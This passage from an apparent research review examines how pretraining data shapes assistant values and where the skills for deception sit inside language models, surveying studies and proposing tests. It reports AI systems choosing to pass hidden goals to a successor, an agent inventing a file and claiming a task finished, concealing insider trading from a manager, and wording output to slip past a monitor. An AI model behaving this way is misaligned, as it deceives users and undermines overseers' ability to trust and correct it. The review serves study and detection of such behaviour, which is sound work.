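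The methods in this section are probably biased toward finding representations that already existed in pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form then, so it was unlikely to learn features that appear only in post-training. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds changes in existing features but not new ones. Extracting a persona vector from an early checkpoint likewise requires a trait that people can describe and that an immature base model can act out. The positive results are still informative because many of these directions do change behaviour, but they don't show what share of the assistant's character comes from pretraining.

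### From traits to goals

Persona vectors are much more direct evidence about dispositions than about goals. In the base-model tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the model wrote at most 64 tokens and another model judged how evil the text was. A character can sound evil for a few sentences without having a stable aim. The working definition of a goal requires that a model try another way to reach an outcome when the first fails, and none of the steering experiments tested for this.

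The preference for spreadsheets and the biased coin come a little closer to goals, because in both cases the model favours one outcome over another. But each is a single choice with no obstacle to get around. A better test would give an assistant a long task in which it could pursue an outcome it seems to prefer, and block the most obvious route. Researchers could then remove the suspected direction from the assistant's activations. If that direction helps represent a goal, the assistant should stop looking for other routes to the outcome but still be able to get around obstacles in other tasks.

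## Does changing the pretraining data change the values a model ends with?

If post-training builds an assistant's values from circuitry learned in pretraining, then changing the pretraining data should change how the finished assistant behaves. This prediction combines three claims: the new text changes the model's dispositions, the change survives post-training, and the text has more effect early in training than the same amount would have later. Only the third claim is specifically about early learning, and it has the weakest support.

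### Documents about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion more in midtraining, a shorter stage of selected text that completes the base model. For some models, the training data also included synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the AI behaving well in one version and badly in the other. These documents made up about 1% of the data in each stage, or 5.5 billion tokens in total.

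To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. The base model with no added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Filtering out most text about AI lowered it to 31%.

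The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these questions, so the models could have learned some of the answers directly. To check, they held back 1,503 other questions for testing. On these, the good documents still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones had no effect. The models seem to have learned something more general from the good documents than a list of answers. But the good documents barely changed the models' scores for broad traits such as openness and extraversion, and fiction with virtuous AI characters was much less effective than documents about high-stakes choices.

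This is good evidence for the first claim, at least for dispositions that show up in a single multiple-choice answer. The models were too small to test as agents.

### What survives post-training

Every model then went through the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that read the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the main set of questions, with no system prompt after post-training.

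| Added documents | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Good AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| Good AI, very end only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 45% |
| Bad AI, very end only | 0.5 billion | 74% | 46% |

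The good documents still made a large difference after post-training, whenever in training they appeared. Strangely, the model given bad documents throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many documents about bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, the model kept a clear representation of misbehaviour from pretraining rather than a tendency to misbehave, and post-training used that representation to discourage misbehaviour, though nobody has looked inside the models to check.

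This post-training included no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used documents from the same collection in a tougher test. After pretraining, a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, was trained on 340 million tokens of good or bad documents. It was then trained to reason through imitation and reinforcement learning, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

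On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good documents still did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most tests of open-ended conversation, the two models behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither kind. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make alignment more salient to the model, in which case it would matter little whether the AI in them behaves well. Because the documents came late in training, the experiment can't show whether the effects of earlier ones would have lasted better.

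A little contrary training can also undo a value. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, and another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

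When the researchers later made the two principles conflict, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a model's stated values can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

The same shift happened in the other direction. The model that had read about cost-cutting dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after 2% of its examples favoured the charter. This suggests that the earlier shift was not simply a return to a profit motive picked up in pretraining. As in the three-weight model earlier in the report, a few examples that the existing solution gets wrong can be enough to train an alternative.

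Other results are more encouraging. In its 2026 work on Model Spec Midtraining, Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of alignment documents before fine-tuning them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good behaviour. However many examples they got, these models misbehaved less when acting as agents than models that were only fine-tuned. Baines and colleagues also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that training on documents about a constitution (a written statement of the values a model should have) can have effects that last through reinforcement learning.

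The second claim is therefore true in some conditions. Changes caused by pretraining text can survive ordinary post-training, and do so best when post-training pushes the model in the same direction. It is not yet known whether they usually survive heavy reinforcement learning on the long tasks where a model's goals would matter most.

### Do models drift back to pretrained behaviour?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a reason why pretraining might win out over post-training. They describe models as elastic, like springs that return to their old shape. Their theory treats a model as a compressor of all its training data and asks what happens when a little new data disturbs it. If D₁ is the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller alignment data, then roughly

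|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how far the new data moves the model away from that dataset's distribution. If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and aligned on a billion, further fine-tuning would disturb the aligned behaviour about a thousand times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

The derivation fits the model to all the data at once, so it doesn't account for the order of the data. If the theory is right, pretraining has the advantage because it uses much more data, not because it comes first. The same amount of text would then have an equally durable effect wherever it appeared in training.

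Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than those with less. The decline later levelled off, and it was initially steeper in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining. This fits the theory, but training on unsafe answers would be expected to make the models somewhat less safe even without any pull from pretraining.

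Another experiment compared checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of fine-tuning. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which Ji and colleagues interpret as resistance to alignment. Some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions also used different text, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may just have been easier to predict.

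*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study, tracked a model's values through post-training and found that pretraining had a less consistent influence. The researchers gave Olmo 3 7B nearly 44,000 requests that each put two values in conflict, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. Another model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking of 265 values. The ranking changed most when the model learned to imitate an assistant's answers and when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. It changed little during reinforcement learning, perhaps because the rewards covered only tasks with checkable answers.

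Imitation made the model safer, and the preference pairs then made it less safe, which could look like a drift back towards the base model. The researchers also swapped the better and worse answers in a sample of 16,000 pairs. The swapped pairs made the model safer and changed its values more than the original pairs did. In this case, it was easier to push the model further from its pretrained behaviour than back towards it.

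The authors also tried to predict changes in values from the training data. They compared directions for each value with the activations that the data produced, and their predictions were generally better than chance. But many of the values rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, so the method may mostly have predicted that tendency. The authors call the results somewhat inconclusive.

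These large changes during post-training show that pretraining doesn't permanently set a model's values. The changes may not have involved new circuitry, since a model can reorder its priorities using the representations it already has.

### An assistant that exists from the first token

Most of the documents in these experiments describe an AI from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model to write as the intended assistant throughout pretraining. They first wrote a constitution of values. Another model then read each chosen document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person comment on it as an assistant with those values. They inserted the comment at that point, after a special token marking the change of speaker.

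The researchers annotated about 10% of the documents in this way, including every document that a classifier rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the 500 billion tokens of training data. The main models had 3 billion parameters.

Post-training then had to connect the assistant to this persona, a step the researchers call persona binding. They used 300,000 conversations in which the same kind of generator, following the same constitution, wrote the assistant's answers. All the models received this post-training, including an ordinary model trained without the comments and one that had not learned from the harmful documents. Comparing the models therefore isolates the effect of the comments in pretraining.

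The most useful test of the third claim compares the model that saw the comments throughout training with one that saw them only in midtraining. Both learned from exactly the same tokens, but in a different order. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with comments throughout made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often. It beat the ordinary model by 18 points, so adding the comments late brought no benefit on this test. It also did 14 points better on the harder questions about the constitution, and it put truthfulness and justice first, while the other models put learning and creativity first.

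Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Removing the model's refusal direction destroyed this resistance, but the models with early comments kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas. Refusing harmful requests and weighing values may therefore depend on different mechanisms, and the timing of the comments may matter only for weighing values.

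Without binding, when post-training used the original answers from public datasets, the early comments gave no clear advantage on the dilemmas. In another test, something the model learned in pretraining did carry over into the assistant's answers. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, while the ordinary model never cited it.

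This result is clearer evidence of persistence than of exaptation. The model had played an assistant with these values since pretraining began, so post-training widened the persona's role rather than giving it an entirely new one. The evidence is also limited. The researchers trained one model per condition and used no reinforcement learning. They scored values by the probability the model gave to each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Further training on chemistry text weakened the values in every model, though they remained stronger in the models with early comments.

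### Is early better than late?

Minder et al. and Tice et al. seem to disagree. Minder et al. found that data added late in training had no effect on how models handled moral dilemmas. Tice et al. found that adding half a billion tokens at the very end worked almost as well as spreading eleven times as many over all of training (models made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13%).

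The second comparison is hard to interpret because the amounts of data differed. The late documents had far more effect per token, but their effect also faded more. Post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices by about 14 percentage points in the model trained on the good documents at the very end, by 18 in the one trained on them in midtraining, and by only 4 in the one trained on them throughout. That could be because early learning lasts longer, or just because the last model was trained on more of the documents. In another set of models, trained on text without most discussion of AI, the better timing depended on the prompt. Late documents led to fewer misaligned choices with no system prompt (12% against 16%), but documents throughout led to fewer when the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless (7% against 12%). With one training run per condition, gaps this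 small may be due to chance.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusals. Before that data was introduced, the models were trained only on text rated safe.

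Under ordinary text generation, models were safest when the safety intervention started after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was the best starting point. Starting at the beginning of pretraining was best only with a search procedure that discards continuations the model itself is likely to tag as harmful. This early start also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's activations.

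An earlier start also meant more safety data, so if anything the design favoured starting at once. Starting at once still did worse under ordinary generation, which is evidence against a simple rule that earlier is better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need stable representations of language and concepts before safety training can make good use of them. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding specialised knowledge as early in training as possible, but that advice may not apply to safety training.

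None of these experiments isolates early data. In every case, the "early" data continued to the end of pretraining, so an advantage could come from spreading it over many contexts rather than from starting early. Minder and colleagues also added the late comments while the learning rate was falling, when each example changes the weights less. A cleaner test would train several models on the same comments at the same learning rate, but show them to each model only in the first, third or last fifth of pretraining. For now, the third claim has good support from one study of values, and the evidence on refusals and jailbreaks mostly goes against it.

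### Why late data can work through old representations

If late data turns out to work as well as early data, that would be strong evidence against early lock-in, the idea that what a model first learns about how an AI behaves fixes its later values. It wouldn't be evidence against reuse, which requires the representations to be old but allows training to connect them to the assistant at any time.

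By the end of pretraining, a model has read about many honest, loyal and treacherous characters, and persona vectors from early checkpoints can still steer a finished assistant. A late document about a trustworthy AI therefore only has to link AI systems to a representation of trustworthiness the model already has, which should take little data. In Tice and colleagues' base models, documents amounting to less than 0.1% of all training text cut misaligned choices from 45% to 1%. Reuse also suggests that very early data might be inefficient, because the representations it needs may not exist yet.

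Reinforcement learning late in training can also have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and their models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. We would expect such a broad effect if the reward strengthened a general representation of good character, but new circuitry that happens to generalise well could also produce it.

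Behaviour alone can't distinguish these possibilities, and almost all the evidence on pretraining data is behavioural. Tice and colleagues have released their models, which would allow a more direct test. A researcher could take the base model from before the final billion tokens, extract the direction that separates well-behaved AI characters from badly behaved ones, and remove it from the model that was then trained on the good documents. If misaligned choices returned to around 45%, and removing a random direction had no such effect, the good documents would have changed the model's choices through a representation it already had.

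## Where in a model would the skills for deception be found?

Every theory of how a model might come to deceive people assumes that it has the skills to do so. Those skills are easier to look for than a hidden goal, because an honest model needs most of them too. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) repeat a point from developmental psychology that an agent who deliberately deceives another must treat the other's false belief as a step in its plan. The agent must track what is true and what the other believes, prefer that the other be misled, and produce a misleading statement.

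Ordinary fiction draws on all four of these skills. Marks et al. give the example of two coworkers, Linda and David, who want the same job. Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he is her rival, and he gives her a lukewarm one. To predict this text well, a model needs some representation of David's real plans, Linda's ignorance of them, his reason for undermining her and the kind of reference he would write.

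| Part of deception | Use in predicting text | What reuse predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking what is true | True claims tend to appear near other true claims | The base model already represents truth, and later deception uses that representation |
| Tracking what another agent believes | Characters speak and act on what they know | Deception uses the machinery for following any story |
| Preferring that the agent be misled | Villains, bluffers and rivals have reasons to mislead | The base model can represent the motive, but later training has to connect it to the assistant |
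| Producing the misleading statement | Text contains lies, jokes and mistakes as well as facts | Deception uses the ordinary machinery for choosing between answers |

If these predictions are right, a model that learns to deceive late in training needs little new circuitry, and an investigator looking for a single deception circuit may not find one.

### Truth and false statements

A model can form a representation of truth without any reward for honesty. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained a small transformer on pairs of statements in which the truth of the first helped predict the truth of the second. The model first memorised the facts perfectly. Much later, after about a million examples, its activations abruptly began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. This order makes sense because a model can't recognise a false claim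 without stored facts to compare it with. If large models develop in the same way, their truth directions form during pretraining.

Large models carry information about whether a statement is true. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classifier that Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained on the activations of Llama-3-8B. It worked best in the middle layers, and at layer 12 of 32 it separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. A model can therefore produce a false answer while its activations contain the information that the answer is false. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information when it lies.

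Studies of instructed lying, in which the prompt tells a model to say something false, have reached different conclusions about how specialised the next step is. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switched off each of the 84 attention heads in three layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one at a time. Only a few mattered much for lying, and the paper calls them "very specific dedicated building blocks". However, that test alone doesn't show that these heads are used only for lying.

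*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which heads that help a model evaluate facts also contribute to instructed lying and to sycophantic agreement with a user's mistake. The researchers ranked the heads in seven models by how strongly they write to the residual stream, once for sycophancy and once for lying, and the two rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks shared six of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. In Qwen3-8B, they shared 25 of the top 34. Some of this overlap may come from heads that write strongly in every task, so a comparison with an unrelated task is as important here as it was for Li and Subramani's circuits.

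Attention heads that affect one kind of deception can also affect another. *The Point of No Return* (2026) chose small sets of heads using a bluffing task and replaced their output with output from honest runs. In two of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, this reduced the likelihood of committing to deception by 58% and 53%, compared with 10% and 14% for random heads. The same heads also had an effect in several settings that the researchers had not used to choose them. But shuffling which honest run supplied the replacement still reduced the likelihood by about a third, so much of the effect didn't depend on the details of the situation.

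### How a model looks up what a character knows

The second part, tracking beliefs, is the best understood. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced it through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of the simple stories they used, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

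The model does this with what the researchers call lookbacks. In a lookback, the model stores a label next to a piece of information and puts a copy of the label where it will need the information later. An attention head can then match the two labels and fetch what is stored. For the question about Carla and the cup, the steps are as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks each person, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
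2. By layers 33 to 38, the position of the word "coffee" also holds the labels of the person and container that go with it, "second person" and "second container".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the final position. These match the labels stored at "coffee", so attention fetches the drink's own label, "second drink".
4. The final position holds "second drink" until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

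The model uses another lookback to track who can see whom. If a sentence in the story establishes that Carla can observe Bob, the model gives that sentence its own label. While processing the question, it uses a copy of this label to fetch information about Bob, probably his label. Its answer about the bottle then changes from "unknown" to "beer".

The best evidence for these steps comes from an experiment that copied activations from one story into another. The correct answer to the original story was "coffee". The researchers used a second story with the people and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, so that its correct answer was "tea". They copied the activations at the final position from the second story into the original. At layers 34 to 52, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", as expected if the activations held the label "first drink", which picks out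 tea in the second story and beer in the original. If the activations had contained the word itself, the answer would have become "tea". After layer 56, the same change gave "tea" in all 80 test cases.

Lookbacks are useful for predicting text because a model processes a story before the next question or event appears. Storing labels lets it find an answer later without working out every possible answer in advance. Lookbacks resemble the induction circuit, since both match a query to a key and then copy something. But Prakash and colleagues stress that an induction circuit passes information about a token only to the position after it, while a lookback puts copies of the same label both where the answer is held and where it is needed. The study used fully trained models, so it can't show whether lookbacks developed from induction heads.

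Most of these steps would also work for tracking which drink is in which container, much like the circuit for objects in boxes that survived fine-tuning. Only the step about who can see whom has much to do with minds. A deceptive model could use all of these steps to keep track of what its victim knows, but removing them would probably damage its ability to follow ordinary stories.

The stories mainly test cases where a character lacks information, which are simpler than cases where a character still believes something that used to be true. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, another collection of belief stories, but outdated beliefs need further study.

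### A mismatch detector that doesn't need a mind

Suppose Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Elm Avenue. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares stories like this with two tasks that have the same structure but involve no beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model is asked where the truck is in the picture. The other uses Python code. If `a` is a list, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

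The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a matched prompt. Some prompt pairs differed only in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date, and others only in the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the heads that registered a mismatch with the current state of the world were mainly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. A mostly different group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer.

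The mismatch heads were much the same in all three tasks. Across the model's 1,920 heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. The researchers also computed the average difference in the heads' output between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added it to 22 mismatch heads while the model read a belief story. Adding this direction shifted the model's preference between the two locations slightly more than a direction computed from belief stories did, and a direction from code had about three quarters of the belief direction's effect. Transfer to code was weaker. On the code task, the belief direction had only 36% of the effect of the code direction, so the tasks share much but not all of this computation.

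The mismatch signal seems to represent whether to use the stored version or the current one, not the answer itself. When the researchers subtracted the signal just before the retrieval heads, those heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, even though Alice had not seen the truck move. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal selects the version and a lookback then fetches it.

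These results make a circuit dedicated to other people's beliefs less likely, although they don't rule one out. A monitor that treated activity in these heads as a sign of deception would raise false alarms whenever a program copied a list. The human brain would have been a misleading guide, since one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

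The study also used simple stories with only two possible answers, and it examined two post-trained models but none of their earlier checkpoints. It therefore shows that different tasks share components, but not that one task took over components that had formed for another. It supports the reuse hypothesis only because the hypothesis predicts general-purpose components.

### Predicting deception several steps ahead

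A model could have all this machinery and never deceive anyone, so some researchers look instead for signs that a particular act of deception is coming. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. In some runs the agent reported the problem. In others it deceived without being told to, for example by inventing a file and presenting the task as finished.

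For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed whether the agent would be deceptive or honest, and used only activations from before that step. They averaged the activations over tokens and steps, then trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500 others. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive run higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50%.

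The detector scored at least 84.9% in every window tested, and 90.4% with the last seven steps before the revealing one left out. The signal was close to useless after the first step of a run (51.2%) and rose to 80.0% after ten steps. The 90.4% score doesn't mean the signal was there from the beginning, because only fairly long runs have any steps left once those seven are removed.

The detector is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't identify how the model deceives. Suppose the activations represent only that the file is missing and the agent has already tried everything obvious. If this agent usually invents a file in that situation, that information alone will predict deception. Activations that represent confusion or a tendency to keep going could also predict it. None of these involves tracking the user's beliefs or wanting the user to be misled. The detector also combines averages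 from every layer, so a high score doesn't show which layers the signal comes from.

Li and colleagues also steered flagged runs towards honesty. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, but steering also turned 13 of the 48 honest runs it affected into deceptive ones. Like other steering results, these show that the direction can influence the outcome, but not that it normally causes the deception. The researchers describe the signals as predictors of behaviour, not direct evidence of deceptive intent.

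### Does it matter what the other party knows?

A better way to test for a deceptive mechanism is to change only what the other party knows. If a model conceals something to mislead someone, it should have less reason to do so when that person already knows the truth. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, includes this test in a wider framework for distinguishing deceptive-looking output from deceptive mechanisms.

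The framework starts with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, although neither decision depends on what anyone will believe. Language models can also produce falsehoods by chance, because a program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In one experiment, Shkolnikov looked at cases where the sampling method could pick a false answer, and about one in five sampled answers was false. For some of these false answers, the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

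Under the framework, three other inferences are unsafe. A model's later report of a secret choice doesn't show that it had made the choice earlier. When models were told to pick one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated a secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A preference for a false answer doesn't show that the benefit of misleading someone caused it, because the model may simply be wrong. Finally, a deceptive strategy may come from the prompt or the training data rather than from the model's own objectives.

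Shkolnikov tested the influence of the other party's knowledge with a story in which an automated trader called Alpha has received a tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, either already knows about the tip or knows only what Alpha reports. When she didn't know about it, the preference for concealing the tip was on average 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. The differences varied widely with the wording of the questions. They were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

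The result is good evidence that both models respond to what the other party knows, at least under some wordings, but weaker evidence that they conceal things to achieve an aim. In an exploratory comparison, telling Alpha to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealment would lose the gains. Supplying the concealment strategy itself had an effect 48 points larger in Gemma and 24 points larger in Qwen than supplying only an objective and circumstances that made concealment useful.

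This contrast could also help locate the mechanism. Researchers could repeat the experiment with Amy while removing the signal from the mismatch heads that Sahin and colleagues studied. If Amy's knowledge then stopped affecting the model's answer, but the model could still accurately report whether Alpha had received a tip, the concealment would depend on the general mismatch detector. Researchers could test the other belief mechanism in the same way by removing the visibility lookback.

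### Why a detector is hard to check

To show where deception happens in a model, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that the field doesn't have enough. The paper distinguishes deception that depends on what a victim believes from simpler kinds. A stick insect's camouflage deceives predators without any decision, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model that learns to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise be responding to the name, without aiming to change what Alice thinks.

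Simpler kinds of deception may lack most of its parts. A trained false answer to a name, for example, needs only the trigger and the answer, so a search for belief tracking or a motive would find neither. The paper predicts that separate mechanisms will often produce such responses, and that a detector for one might not work on another.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. One honesty test tells the model that it is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply as a scene, describing its posture and expression between lines of dialogue. It may have represented a character who wants to mislead the president without any preference for misleading the actual user. A prompt can seem to change what a model treats as true, too. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found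 it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, so its false statements about its identity may not have been lies.

Deceptive plans may not share any internal sign. The paper compares this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any component that represents discovered attacks. A model could similarly arrive at misleading plans through general reasoning. Researchers could still locate that reasoning, but it would look much the same when the model was planning something honest.

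### Human deceit as a guide

The persona selection model gives more reason for optimism. Marks and colleagues predict that when the Assistant behaves deceptively, the language model will represent this much as it represents deceptive people in its pretraining text. If they are right, developers could use the many human lies in books and conversations to find the relevant representations before any assistant has deceived anyone.

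Some existing results fit the idea that deception reuses circuitry learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues on features for traits such as secrecy and sycophancy, which respond strongly to text in which people show those traits. Adding these features to the model's activations makes the Assistant show the traits too. The content of a deception can also come from pretraining. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to hide its interest in making paperclips. That goal is common in stories about dangerous AI and is very unlikely to have come from post-training. Because the model seems to have drawn on fictional machines here, text about human liars may not be enough to find the representations it uses to deceive. Interpretability tools may also find reused representations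 more easily than new ones.

Marks and colleagues also describe how an assistant could mislead people without simulating a deceptive persona. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, no character is lying because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system as a whole still gives a misleading answer.

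A direction extracted from human lies might detect the dishonest Alice but miss the switch to Bob. Shkolnikov's test could help distinguish the two cases, because a lying Alice might give up the pretence if the user already knew that she had followed the Olympics, while a switch triggered only by the topic would still bring in Bob. An investigator who suspected a switch would have to look for whatever selects the persona, and examples of human lies would be little help in finding it.

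### Which parts could be located in advance?

Truth tracking is the best candidate for a deception skill that investigators could locate. They could extract a direction for it from a base model and reasonably expect a later deceptive assistant to carry the same information, probably in a similar place. Belief tracking is nearly as good a candidate, because researchers now know what kinds of operation to look for and how to test for them. They still have to find the particular attention heads in each model, though, and should expect those heads to be active in much honest work too. The heads are fairly likely to be in the middle or later layers, but knowing this narrows the search only a little.

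Some of the machinery for producing misleading statements can be identified before a model deceives anyone on its own initiative. This includes attention heads that matter for bluffing or instructed lying, some of which also matter in other settings. These heads may matter less when a model misleads by omission or careful wording, where no individual sentence has to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a model that learned to summarise loan applications from people of certain nationalities in more critical language, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality.

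The preference for misleading someone is the hardest part of deception to locate in advance. A base model probably represents this motive when it models characters who have it, so researchers could find and monitor that representation. But they couldn't tell from the base model which situations, if any, would later activate it in the assistant. Post-training could link a situation to the motive through a small change in any of many places. It could also produce misleading behaviour without the motive, through a trigger or a change of persona.

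## Can goals be forecast by watching a model train?

Checkpoints saved during post-training might show some of a base model's motives becoming connected to the assistant. Researchers can't tell from the base model alone which motives those will be. Developmental interpretability is the study of how mechanisms form, change and settle during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares it to embryology and the study of finished models to anatomy. The safety argument is that developers who notice an unwanted mechanism forming can still change the training, while studying a finished model reveals it only after training has ended.

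Forecasting a model's goals this way requires the mechanism to be visible before the behaviour is. Barez and colleagues describe cases where it was. In one, attention circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had stopped improving, and its performance then rose quickly. Another is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get unseen ones right. The circuit for the general method grows gradually for a long time before accuracy on the unseen examples jumps.

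However, to measure that growth, researchers first had to work out the finished circuit and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. Someone forecasting a goal would have no finished circuit to look for.

### How much room the weights have

The local learning coefficient can register a change in a network without anyone knowing what has formed. It measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the current checkpoint. When ε is small, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor that appears in some networks,

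V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is larger, the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks faster as the allowed loss falls.

An example with two weights shows how this works. If moving away from the checkpoint raises the loss by w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises by w₁² alone, the second weight can vary freely and the good settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. If it rises by w₁⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is ¼. Cutting the allowed increase in loss, ε, a hundredfold shrinks these regions by factors of 100, 10 and about 3. All three networks have two weights and could have the same loss, but the data constrains some more tightly than others.

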